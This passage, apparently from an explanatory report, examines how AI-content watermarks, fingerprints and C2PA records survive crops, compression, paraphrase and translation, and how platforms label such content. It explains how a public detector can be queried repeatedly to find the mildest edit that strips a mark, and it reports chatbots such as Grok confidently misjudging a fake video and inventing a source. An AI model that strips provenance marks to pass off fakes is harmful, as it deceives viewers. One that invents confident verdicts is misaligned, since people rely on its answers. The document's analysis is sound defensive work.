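TrustMark reached only 60% even when the crop kept 70% of each side. Watermark Anything does better because it detects the mark at each pixel instead of across the whole picture, but its message has only 32 bits, compared with 256 for PixelSeal.

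### Detection rates for images

The highest published detection rates come from a comparison by Gowal and colleagues at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit to 10,000 photographs and set the range of strengths for each edit so that human raters judged that the pictures kept reasonable quality and the same content. The table shows the share of marked pictures that the detectors found, first with a random strength from that range and then with the most severe one.

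| Edit and strength | SynthID, partner version | Watermark Anything | TrustMark-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 edits, random | 99.98% | 90.6% | 79% |
| All 30 edits, most severe | 99.72% | 83.4% | 69% |
| Spatial edits, random | 99.98% | 84.3% | 41% |
| Spatial edits, most severe | 99.97% | 76.0% | 26% |
| Several edits together, random | 99.96% | 96.1% | 64–66% |
| Several edits together, most severe | 98.06% | 56.0% | 21–22% |

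The last two rows come closest to what happened to the bridge picture, since most copies go through more than one edit. Even there, SynthID's detector missed only about one picture in 50. Google trained the product and also chose the edits and their strengths, so an independent test with other edits might find lower detection rates. But SynthID's lead over the other methods is so wide that different edits would probably not erase it.

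Comparing rates across papers is risky because, as Bistroń and Piotrowski point out, "JPEG quality 50" causes different amounts of damage in different software and on different pictures. They recommend reporting both the edit's nominal setting and how much it degraded the picture.

A survival rate also means little without the false-positive rate. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the built-in detector of TrustMark's four variants on four versions of each unmarked picture, and it reported a mark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures. This happens because the detector's error correction repairs a damaged message by finding a valid one close to it, and the random bits from an unmarked picture are sometimes close to a valid message too.

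Those false positives disappeared when the researchers checked for one particular message and required at least 74 of its 100 bits to match. A provider could use this stricter check by putting the same message in every picture, but then the message couldn't point to a separate metadata record for each one. If the message varies between pictures, each additional message to check against adds a chance of a false match.

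A watermark may survive as a sign of AI origin but fail as a pointer to lost metadata, because a pointer works only if the whole message is recovered. After JPEG compression at quality 75, PixelSeal's detector read 98.8% of the bits correctly, and every picture passed a test with a false-match probability below one in a million. However, all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the pictures. TrustMark's error correction recovered the whole message every time at its default strength. A provider that wants to restore records therefore needs error correction, plus another safeguard against the false positives that error correction produces.

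### Fingerprints and the size of the database

Minor edits barely change a picture's fingerprint. Meta's PDQ, for instance, reduces a picture to 256 bits that describe its coarse pattern of light and dark. Cropping changes that pattern. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped product photographs to 70% of their width and height and searched a database of about 99,000 images, PDQ never ranked the right original first. DINOv2-S, a small general-purpose image model whose output can be used as a fingerprint, ranked it first 91% of the time.

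A checker must match edited copies to the right picture in its database and also reject pictures that are not in the database. One study therefore set a threshold at which one comparison in ten million would give a false match. Across 35 edits, many of them severe, PDQ recognised 49.5% of the copies at that threshold, DINOv2-S recognised 61.2%, and the best method, which had been trained specifically on edited copies, recognised 75.5%.

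With 99,000 images in the database, that threshold gives about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures, and the number grows in proportion to the database. If Google kept fingerprints of its ten billion marked images and video frames, the same threshold would produce about 1,000 false matches for every picture checked. Gowal and colleagues give this growth and the cost of storage as reasons to keep fingerprints only for a limited period. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by requiring both a valid watermark and a matching fingerprint to protect against forged marks.

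Many of the false matches come from near-copies, such as the same design on different phone cases in the product catalogue. When the researchers left such variants in and counted them as errors, the threshold had to be so strict that no method recognised more than 24% of the copies. An image generator that offers four versions of every picture would create the same problem. Matching the wrong version would matter less for detecting AI origin, since all four are AI-made, but it could attach the wrong metadata record.

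Using a watermark and a fingerprint together identified only a few more copies than using either alone. In the same tests, TrustMark's detector recovered the message from 62% of the copies and DINOv2-S recognised 61%. At least one of them succeeded for 69%, rather than the roughly 85% expected if they failed independently, because large crops, strong rotations and screenshots defeated both. The researchers tested each of a long list of edits once, so these percentages show how much the methods' failures overlap, not how many copies in circulation a provider could recognise.

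A provider that uses both a watermark and a fingerprint should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, because the watermark changes the picture. With that change alone, 62% of images no longer matched their original fingerprints under the Image-Code, an open international standard, compared with 0.3% under PDQ.

### Screenshots, cameras and clips

Results for screenshots depend on what else is in them. Kazempourradi and colleagues placed each picture inside a screenshot template, like a phone screenshot that shows a post and the buttons around it. Neither TrustMark nor DINOv2-S worked well, and the best fingerprint ranked the right original first only 18% of the time. Both methods summarise the whole image, and most of each screenshot was not the original picture.

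A screenshot that shows only the picture is a milder case, since it amounts to resizing the image and saving it in a new format. Image watermarks generally survive both. OpenAI also states that watermarks can last better than metadata through screenshots, though it gives no rate. People who want to check a screenshot of the bridge post should therefore crop it to the picture first, because they can conclude very little from a negative result on the uncropped version.

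Filming a screen adds a slanted view, imperfect focus, camera noise and another round of compression. In a simulation of these effects on still pictures, TrustMark's watermark survived better than the DINOv2-S fingerprint. The simulation left out the ripple patterns that often appear when someone films a display, so a real phone may do more damage. Another image watermark, StegaStamp, was designed specifically to survive printing and re-photographing, but it left the most visible traces of the eight methods Google compared.

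Video fingerprints varied widely in how well they survived simulated screen recording. One built on PDQ ranked the right clip first 99% of the time, while another, also built on PDQ, never did. The first blends the features of all the frames into one description, and the second requires individual frames to match closely.

Video watermarks survive clipping better than notices do, because they repeat throughout the frames. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked 120 five-second clips with Video Seal and put them through 24 edits, including inserting a 2.5-second excerpt into another video. The detector found the watermark in 92% of the edited clips, with a false-match probability of at most one in a million for each message checked. It also worked on kinds of crop that it had failed on in still images, probably because it combines its readings from all the frames. Both the watermark and the fingerprints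 failed when the clip was reduced to a small picture-in-picture.

Making a video watermark stronger doesn't always help it survive compression. In a separate test with six clips, Video Seal's detector read every bit of a moderately strong watermark correctly after ordinary H.264 compression, but only 95.4% of bits when the watermark was nearly three times as strong. Compression distorts such a strong pattern, and the detector had not trained on it. Six clips are too few for precise rates, and Bistroń and Piotrowski warn that averages hide how much more the same compression setting damages some scenes than others.

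Audio watermarks also involve a trade-off between hiding the mark and keeping it intact. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two versions of AudioSeal, an open watermark that carries a 16-bit message. The standard version kept the whole message in 97.8% of recordings after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second. The detector found no mark in any of 46 unmarked clips, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent.

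Watermarks are harder to preserve through old telephone systems, which sample sound 8,000 times a second and so keep only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. AudioSeal's standard version puts most of its signal below about 2,000 hertz, and the detector still read 99.9% of the bits. The version for live streaming puts most of its signal between 4,000 and 6,000 hertz, and the detector did no better than guessing. Tests with MP3 files would not reveal this problem to someone choosing a watermark for a voice assistant.

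AudioSeal did much worse on a tougher list of 20 edits that included loud background music, short excerpts and a simulated re-recording. The detector recovered the exact message in 24% of cases, while Chromaprint, an open audio fingerprint, identified 67% at a threshold aimed at 1% false positives. Chromaprint also recognised every five-second excerpt from a 30-second track, while a fingerprint that condensed the whole file into a single code recognised only 10%. Neither the watermark nor the fingerprints survived changes in pitch or speed, even a 5% increase in speed that a listener might miss. People often speed up clips to fit a time limit. The marks in ChatGPT's audio use SynthID, which may hold up better or worse than these open models.

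### When someone rewrites the text

Pasting a chatbot's answer into an email removes everything except the words. A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it "travels with the text", as Anthropic puts it. But a shorter excerpt gives weaker evidence. The 200-word passage from earlier, with 130 favoured words, was 4.2 standard deviations above chance, while a 50-word excerpt with the same share of favoured words is only 2.1 above.

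Mixing marked text into other writing also weakens the evidence. If a student pastes the 200 words into an essay of 2,000, the 30 extra favoured words remain, but the count varies more by chance in a longer text, so the excess falls to 1.3 standard deviations. The detector could test shorter stretches of the essay instead, but each test adds a chance of a false positive, so each needs a stricter threshold.

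Paraphrasing removes some of the evidence of a watermark. Suppose someone replaces half the words in a 200-word watermarked passage. The 100 remaining words contain 65 that the watermark favours, and the 100 new words contain about 50, as any unmarked text would. The total of 115 is 15 above chance, or 2.1 standard deviations. About one unmarked passage in 60 would score that high.

This calculation overstates the surviving evidence because it ignores how the detector decides which words are favoured. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the set of favoured words depends on the preceding word, so a surviving word counts as evidence only if the word before it has also survived. If the replacements are scattered at random, only a quarter of the passage meets this condition, and the excess falls to 1.1. In SynthID-Text, the scores depend on the four preceding tokens, so changing one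 token disrupts its own score and those of the next four.

The table shows what remains of the original 4.2 standard deviations after scattered replacements, treating each word as one token.

| Words replaced | Each word counts alone | Depends on one preceding word | Depends on four preceding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The position of the changes matters as much as their number. If someone rewrites only the second half of the passage, almost every surviving word keeps its neighbours, and the excess stays near 2.1 in all three columns. Real editing falls between these extremes.

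Making the key depend on neighbouring words gives up some resistance to replaced words, but it helps the mark survive cuts, insertions and excerpts. A deletion affects only the next few words. If the key depended on each word's position instead, deleting one word near the beginning would shift every later word by one and ruin the whole mark.

Detection of OpenAI's textGrain drops to 17% after 25% of the words change, according to Rijo's article. The starting point was probably the 80% to 95% that the detector reached on unedited passages, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the changed words merely stopped counting, detection would fall only to roughly 52% to 74%, so each change probably also spoils the evidence from the words around it.

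A careful person might easily change a quarter of the words while adapting a chatbot's draft to their own voice. Anthropic expects that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely". Even if that is true, its detector may not be able to report the mark with confidence. Anthropic hasn't published detection rates for edited text, and OpenAI's figure may not apply to Claude because the two methods differ. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) rates the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues as fragile under paraphrase and SynthID-Text as moderately robust if the text is long. The table above suggests the opposite order, but it assumes that both marks start out equally strong.

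A complete rewrite removes the mark, and Anthropic argues that one can then question whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person has rethought every sentence, but less convincing if another program has reworded the text and kept its structure and arguments. If that program is a chatbot that marks its output, the new text carries the chatbot's mark, and the first provider's detector finds nothing.

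The Code counts paraphrase and "translation cycles", meaning translation into another language and back, among the typical operations that marks should withstand. It requires this only where technically feasible, and that condition matters greatly for free-form text. Such text has no signed metadata to fall back on, and rewording destroys its watermark. Checking a text against a provider's log of its own output would help only if the check compared meanings instead of exact words, and it might then wrongly match texts that people wrote themselves on the same subject.

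Translation replaces every word, which can make a text watermark hard to detect. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* reports that Google acknowledges its SynthID-Text detector is much less confident after translation. It also mentions a 2024 study in which translation sometimes reduced detection of three other watermarks to near chance.

Translation can add a watermark as well as remove one, because Claude marks its own translations. Anthropic's detector would find no watermark in a person's Romanian translation of an English article by Claude, but it would find one in Claude's English translation of an article that a person wrote in Romanian.

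## Who reads the marks, and does the answer reach the viewer?

Even a watermark that survives every crop helps viewers only if software detects it and someone displays the result. A viewer can check one picture in a public detector, but only the platform can check pictures for everyone in advance. When the reader posts the picture of the flooded bridge to a social network, the platform has one good chance to learn where the picture came from, because it usually writes a new file right afterwards, and that file may not keep the marks.

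### What happens at upload

A platform can gather evidence in four ways before it decides on a notice.

1. It reads the metadata, which may hold a C2PA record or the unsigned IPTC field. This is quick and needs no secret key.
2. It runs a watermark detector, if it has one that matches. A company that also makes AI generators has at least its own.
3. It asks the uploader, usually through a switch in the upload form.
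4. It runs forensic detection on the content itself.

The platform then decides whether to show a notice, how to word it, and whether to put it on the post or in a menu.

Google's advertising systems keep the advertiser's declaration separate from the marks. According to Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026), Google introduced a setting in July 2026 for advertisers to declare whether an ad contains AI material. Google's own generative tools write a SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata into an ad whatever the advertiser declares. The notice appears in a panel called "How this ad was made", which people see only if they open the ad's menu.

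### What the large platforms do

YouTube first relies on uploaders to disclose AI use. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires disclosure if a video makes a real person appear to do something they did not do, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. Uploaders must also disclose AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video. They do not have to disclose beauty filters, an AI-written script or a voice-over in a clone of their own voice.

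Since May 2026, YouTube has also added notices automatically. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), it does this when a creator has not said whether they used AI but its "internal signals" point to significant photorealistic use. Videos made with YouTube's own AI tools and videos with C2PA metadata can also get an automatic notice. The creator receives a message and can remove the notice by answering "No", unless it is based on the use of YouTube's own tools, C2PA metadata or a manual review.

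This sensibly gives a signed record more weight than a forensic guess, but the record is also the easiest evidence to delete. Someone can upload a fake without its record and answer "No" if an automatic notice appears, which leaves the video without a notice until a person at YouTube reviews it. Creators who consistently fail to disclose risk losing the video or their share of YouTube's revenue programme.

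For videos made with outside tools, YouTube carries over C2PA information from version 2.1 onwards if it shows that AI made the entire video. An "Info from" line under the notice often names the signer. This rule would not cover a real shot of the bridge with AI floodwater, because its record would show that AI made only part of it. In October, *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that YouTube was also identifying AI-made songs in its music service and main app.

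Meta treats partly generated content similarly. When its systems find a signal that AI created a post, Meta puts "AI info" on the post. When the signal shows that AI only modified it, the information appears behind the Options button. If an editing tool had added the water to a real photograph of the bridge, the information would be behind that button, although the edited photograph might deceive people just as well as a wholly generated image.

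Meta requires uploaders to label photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images. A picture that has lost its metadata can therefore appear on Facebook without a label even if its uploader follows every rule. Meta reads C2PA metadata in advertisements to recognise work done with outside tools such as Photoshop, according to Social Media Today. Instagram is also testing a label for people who regularly post AI content, but, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*, it works only if creators choose to use it.

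On Google Search, a user can upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI made it, and Search looks for a SynthID watermark. Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature* reports that Android users can do the same with a picture on their screen. In one of Google's examples, the answer was that a Pixel phone had taken the photograph and someone had later edited it with AI in Google Photos. That answer is far more useful than "AI info", but it reaches only people who ask.

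LinkedIn reads C2PA records but not the IPTC field, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026). X has moved away from the C2PA system. The company, then called Twitter, belonged to the C2PA group until Elon Musk bought it, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

TikTok (2025) requires people to label realistic AI content, reads C2PA records and runs its own detection models. Because C2PA records can be lost, TikTok announced in November 2025 that it would also add an invisible watermark that "only we can read" to content made with its tools. By then it had labelled over 1.3 billion videos, and C2PA has since put the total at more than 3 billion pieces of content. TikTok also lets users choose how much AI content appears in their feeds, so a mark can be useful even if viewers see no notice.

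Meta similarly reports that Facebook displayed the "AI info" notice on over 360 million pieces of content in 29 days of October 2024. Totals like these show that the systems run on a very large scale, but not what share of AI-made uploads gets a notice. Outsiders can measure that share only by uploading content they know to be AI-made.

### What outside tests found

In October 2025, Washington Post journalists generated one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had a C2PA record issued by OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, a label in the expanded description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

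One clip cannot give a reliable labelling rate, but the removal of the metadata in all eight cases is strong evidence that stripping was normal. A platform that removes the record from the public copy may still have read it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform could read the record, show a notice and publish the file without metadata, and its own viewers would lose little. The harm comes when someone downloads the clip and posts it elsewhere, because the next platform has no record to read.

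In Indicator's first audit, about a third of 516 posts received a correct notice. Pinterest did best, but it labelled only 55% of AI images. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators. In early 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 new images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, on the same five platforms. The table combines the results in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with IPTC's account of which companies' marks each platform recognised.

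| Platform | Share labelled | Marks recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised all content from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised content from OpenAI and Meta, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all content from OpenAI, missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some of Meta's images |

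OpenAI and Google both write the source type into a C2PA record, but they use different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software could not interpret Google's more complex one. Meta AI writes the same value into the ordinary IPTC field, which Instagram checked but LinkedIn and YouTube did not. Instagram did not check C2PA records.

If Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally often, 67% is two companies out of three. LinkedIn and Pinterest then missed everything from one company, rather than every third post at random, and a software update could fix that. The percentages also depend on the mixture of generators, so a LinkedIn feed full of pictures from Meta AI would have had no automatic notices. IPTC recommends that generators write both forms of metadata, which takes little effort and would have closed most of these gaps.

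Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit, and YouTube may have improved further, since its automatic notices began after the second audit. Indicator used generators whose makers had promised to mark their output, so labelling rates for content from other tools are probably much lower.

The record can also be lost before the platform receives the file. In The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter who used Sora's download button got a video with its metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file with none. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, lost the metadata by saving an AI-made video on a laptop before uploading it to a different platform. Neither action takes technical skill, and many people who do the same won't know they have removed anything.

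For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 videos from TikTok and YouTube Shorts through AI-related hashtags and checked a sample by hand against the platforms' own rules. On TikTok, creators had added nearly all the notices themselves, and many videos that should have had one did not. YouTube had more notices, but often on videos that did not need them. People who use a hashtag such as #aigenerated are usually open about using AI, so the sample probably understates how often deceptive videos lack a notice. Both platforms have since changed their systems.

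### Detectors that anyone can use, and some that few can

Laws now require many providers to offer detectors, but they don't require platforms to use them. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, concludes that individual users may still have to check for watermarks themselves. These are the main tools they can use.

| Tool | What it checks | What it looks for | Who can use it |
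|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio, PDFs | C2PA records and SynthID watermarks from OpenAI | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text | textGrain watermark | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Gemini app | Images, audio, video under 90 seconds | Google's SynthID watermarks, and C2PA records from many companies | Anyone signed in, about ten checks of each kind a day |
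| SynthID Detector | Images, audio, video | SynthID watermarks from Google and its partners | Anyone |
| Claude Content Checker | Files | C2PA records from Anthropic | Anyone |
| Claude's text detector | Text | Claude's watermark | Eligible organisations, such as regulators and news media, and some businesses checking their own Claude output |
| Content Credentials viewer | Media files | C2PA records from any company | Anyone |

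Developers can also build OpenAI's checks into their own software for free, within usage limits. OpenAI grants higher limits for public-interest work such as fact-checking and newsroom verification, but not for commercial fraud prevention. OpenAI has no video checker, having discontinued Sora. Some journalists try to get around this by uploading screenshots of a video, according to an overview of detectors by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026).

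Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, opened detectors in the summer of 2026. Meta's accepts images, audio, video or the address of a public post, and looks for a watermark called Content Seal. Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 pictures from the company's new image generator, and it verified all of them. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and half of their original size, the detector missed 55%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

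In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with large generators of images, video or sound. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies had none, and that only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every image made by its own company's AI. They searched days after the laws requiring detectors took effect, so some of the seven may have released one since.

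A detector's "nothing found" should mean only that the tool found no mark it can read. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their own content can produce this result, for instance if it came from a model that did not yet add marks.

Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* is less careful. It says that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image, though another company's might have. That is wrong because, as the same page warns, the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations. Someone who misses the warning could accept a fake made with Google's own generator as genuine.

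Two Google tools can also give different results for the same picture. Gemini recognises only SynthID watermarks from Google's AI, while Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* announces that the SynthID Detector also covers content from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, with Apple to follow. A screenshot of a ChatGPT picture has no metadata, which leaves only the watermark, so the detector may identify the picture while Gemini finds nothing. Gemini supports C2PA records only from version 2.2 and only if they are stored in the file, whereas YouTube, which Google owns, accepts version 2.1. Gemini cannot use a record recovered through soft binding, because the recovered copy is stored on a server.

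Asking a general chatbot whether a video is real is even riskier, because the chatbot may guess. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of fake videos made with Sora. Another chatbot, Grok, attributed one fake to a non-existent programme called "Sora News" and called it authentic. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, notes that neither chatbot's owner claims its chatbot can recognise the company's own content. Gemini, which does have a watermark check, correctly identified all five Google-made images after NewsGuard had removed the visible watermarks.

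### Why one company's detector cannot read another's mark

C2PA records work across companies because checking a signature requires only a public key. A watermark detector needs the same method and secret key that created the pattern. Anthropic cites both requirements to explain why its detector cannot recognise text from other chatbots.

In the million-pixel bridge picture, a detector with the right key adds up a million changes of one step each. Another company's key gives an unrelated set of pluses and minuses, so about half the changes add to the total and half subtract from it. They typically leave a total of about 1,000 steps, while the picture's own detail shifts it by about 10,000. So a detector with the wrong key cannot distinguish the mark from noise, even though the mark is at full strength.

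The same is true of text. If one provider's key favours 130 words in a 200-word passage, another provider's key would favour about 100, as it would in a passage a person wrote. Companies can solve this by sharing a method and letting one operator read everyone's marks, as Google does for its SynthID partners. Otherwise, a fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin has to try one detector after another.

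Trying many detectors takes time and also raises the chance of a false positive. If a fact-checker submits a real photograph to 13 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one flags it as AI-generated is about 1.3%. A platform that checked a million real photographs a day this way would wrongly flag some 13,000 of them, instead of 1,000 with a single detector.

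### How open access can weaken a secret mark

A public detector also helps people who want to remove a watermark, because they can use it to check whether they have succeeded. Someone can compress the bridge picture, submit it, and compress it a little more if the detector still finds the mark. If stronger compression never restores the mark, they can save time by starting in the middle of the range of quality settings and halving the range after each answer. With 100 settings, seven checks are enough to find the mildest one that defeats the detector, which keeps the picture's quality as high as this method allows.

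Gemini's limit of about ten image checks a day does not prevent this for a single picture, but it does slow down gathering the thousands of answers that would be useful for building a general removal tool. A detector that reports a confidence score would make the search easier, since a falling score shows that an edit is working even before the mark disappears. The same feedback can help someone who copies a watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it.

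Publishing the key would be worse, because anyone could then compute the pattern and subtract it without trial and error. TikTok uses a watermark that only it can read so that others will find it harder to remove, but this also prevents other platforms from reading it. TikTok has since opened a preview page where people can check individual files, accepting some risk of removal. For text, OpenAI and Anthropic instead restrict detection to approved users.

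This restriction also affects social media. OpenAI does not currently accept applications from platforms that only want to check posts, and Anthropic's list of eligible organisations does not mention them. A platform therefore has no general way to read the watermark in a chatbot-written post, even one pasted unchanged, and can only ask the author or guess from the style.

### Content that never had a mark

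A mark can be read only if someone has added it. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters, so people who run them on their own computers can skip a separate marking step. Even if newer models mark their own output, as with Stable Signature, older versions that don't are still in circulation, and nobody can recall them.

Other services could mark their content but don't. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* observes that many image tools have little incentive to do so. A service that sells fake nudes or cloned voices would lose customers if its output were labelled as AI-generated. Legal pressure works best on companies with a reputation and a local office, so unmarked content will probably come increasingly from the tools that deceivers prefer.

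Companies that mark AI-generated content don't mark all of it. OpenAI doesn't mark output from some older models that it is about to retire, including gpt-image-1, and the marks on output from its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service vary by model and type of content. Claude's C2PA metadata is included only in files that Claude itself creates, so it is missing from a PDF that a developer makes from Claude's text with other software.

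Private messages are largely outside the system. Meta's description of its notices covers posts, stories, reels and threads. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company's servers cannot read a picture, so they cannot look for a mark. The app on the recipient's phone could look for one after decryption, but it would need the detector or a C2PA reader on the device. People may also be less inclined to check the picture of the flooded bridge if a cousin sends it than if a stranger posts it.

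### How many viewers are told?

An example with invented figures shows how losses along the way add up. Suppose the news site's picture of the bridge has an "AI-generated" icon in the corner, a C2PA record and a watermark, and people copy and repost it many times. Assume each copy has the same number of viewers and each kind of loss happens independently.

1. The icon survives in 70% of the copies.
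2. The record survives in 30% and the watermark in 90%. Both are missing in 70% × 10% = 7% of the copies, so 93% still have some mark.
3. Platforms act on 30% of the surviving marks by adding a notice of their own. They therefore do so for 93% × 30% = 28% of the copies.
4. Of the 30% of copies without an icon, platforms add a notice to 28%, which is about 8% of all copies.

Together, 70% + 8% = 78% of viewers are told. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

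| Assumption | Viewers told |
|---|---|
| As above | 78% |
| Some mark survives in every copy | 79% |
| Platforms act on 60% of surviving marks | 87% |
| The generator adds no mark | 70% |
| Nobody adds an icon | 28% |

Making the marks perfect would add less than one percentage point, while doubling how often platforms act would add eight. The last row applies to pictures that private individuals post without a notice. If only one viewer in three looks at the notice, the 78% falls to 26%.

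The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. A reader who takes a screenshot and crops off the edge with the icon removes the notice and the C2PA record at once, leaving only the watermark. If platforms responded to watermarks as often as to records, they would inform viewers about 90% × 30% = 27% of such copies, nearly the same as before.

But the audits suggest that platforms depend heavily on metadata. Suppose a platform ignores watermarks and adds a notice whenever it finds a record. If copies lost their icons and records independently, 70% + 30% × 30% = 79% of viewers would see an icon or a notice. If all the copies without an icon were cropped screenshots, none of them would have a record. The platform would then add notices only to copies that still had their icons, and the share would fall to 70%.

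If the same platform could also run the generator's watermark detector, and acted on every result, it would add a notice to 90% of the cropped screenshots. The share of viewers shown a notice would rise to 97%.

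## What should happen when the notice and the mark disagree?

A platform that added a notice after every positive detector result would reach nearly all viewers of marked content, but it would also put notices on genuine photographs that the detector wrongly flagged. Correct results can cause problems too, because the bridge picture may circulate with a watermark and no caption, or with a caption and no watermark, and neither shows that anyone has done anything wrong.

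| Disagreement | Common explanations | Safe to infer | Not safe to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark but no notice | The law required no notice; someone cropped it out; the publisher ignored the rule | A particular company's AI tool probably processed the content | That the publisher broke a rule, or that the content is false |
| A notice but no mark | A screenshot or re-encoding removed the mark; the generator never added one; the notice is wrong | Someone declared that AI was involved | That the notice is right, or that it is wrong |
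| A signed record that names a camera, and an AI watermark | Someone photographed a screen; an editing program left out an AI edit; the detector made a mistake; the record is false | At least one of the two is wrong or incomplete | Which one |
| An "AI-generated" notice, and a record of a small AI edit | The platform uses one notice for every degree of AI use | AI changed part of the picture | That AI made the whole picture |
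| A watermark in text that a person wrote | AI corrected, reworded or translated it | AI chose some of the words | That the ideas or the first draft came from AI |

A mark without a notice is often lawful. In the EU, a publisher can leave the notice off an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the draft guidelines, the reviewer needs relevant expertise and must check the content itself, so a spelling check or a quick sign-off is not enough. An article that meets these conditions may still carry Claude's watermark, so the watermark alone does not show that the publisher broke the law.

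A notice without a mark is weak evidence of how a picture was made, since anyone can type "AI-generated" under it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report of January 2026, suggests that software compare a visible notice with the file's signed metadata. That would help when the metadata has survived, but missing metadata does not contradict the notice.

### When two marks contradict each other

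*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-generated pictures that had both an AI watermark and a valid signed record mentioning only a human edit. The public Content Credentials checker showed such a picture as human-edited, because it reads the record and does not check the watermark. When the researchers gave the same picture an accurate record, the checker identified it as AI-generated. In both cases it also warned that it did not recognise the signer, because the researchers had used their own certificate.

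They propose reading both marks and sorting each file into one of four states.

- With neither mark, there is nothing to go on.
- With only a watermark, there is evidence of AI origin but no history.
- With only a valid record, the record stands alone.
- With both, the software compares them, and raises an alarm if the record does not disclose AI.

This check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. Of these, 2,000 were contradictory, and the researchers had altered 1,500 of those by compressing them, cropping them or simulating screenshots. The set-up contributed a lot to the perfect score, because the researchers used one robust watermark, knew its message and did the signing themselves. They tested no signed photographs from real cameras, so the result does not show how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's work.

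The check also cannot show which mark is wrong. The researchers call this contradiction an "authenticated fake", but it can arise innocently. Editing programs do not have to look for a watermark in the pictures they open, so someone who brightens a copy of the bridge picture that has lost its record may create a contradiction without knowing it. The researchers suggest that C2PA require signing software to look for a watermark before it writes a record. This would prevent many contradictions if the software had access to the right detectors.

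People can add false marks to genuine content, so a mark does not prove that AI made the content, even if a detector reads the mark correctly.

### "Made with AI"

Meta found in 2024 that a small edit can cause a lot of trouble for AI labelling. In February its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, recommended that it label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it. From May, Meta added a "Made with AI" notice when it found standard AI indicators in a file or when the person posting disclosed AI use.

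Photographers soon found Meta's "Made with AI" notice on their own photographs. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) reported that many Photoshop tools triggered the notice even when AI had left at least 99% of the final picture untouched. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reported that in PetaPixel's tests, using generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta supplied, acknowledges that the notices surprised many creators.

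The metadata in these files was probably accurate, because a generative tool had changed something. Meta's mistake was turning "AI changed part of this" into "Made with AI". On 1 July it changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording was more accurate, but Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash* found that people who clicked on it still saw the old "made with AI" message, now with an explanation that the picture might be generated or only edited. Meta later moved the information about edited pictures into a menu, which spares photographers a prominent label but also hides serious alterations.

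The new wording did not fix an unfairness that PetaPixel pointed out. A photographer who removed a speck with Photoshop got a notice, while someone who generated a whole scene with a tool that added no indicators might not get one. Platforms that rely on metadata will be hardest on people whose software discloses AI use.

Meta has a more sensible rule for advertisements made with its own AI tools. Minor changes such as resizing and colour correction get no notice. Ads that AI created or materially edited get a notice in their menu, or next to the word "Sponsored" if the picture contains a photorealistic AI-generated person.

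"Materially" is hard to define. The share of changed pixels is a poor guide, since replacing a face of 100 by 100 pixels changes only 1% of a million-pixel photograph, while reducing noise in the sky may change 40% and deceive nobody. Microsoft's report recommends that checkers show where the edits are and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that people can judge for themselves. This is better than a percentage, but it works only if the record survives and the editing tool logged the edited region.

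### Text that Claude has only tidied

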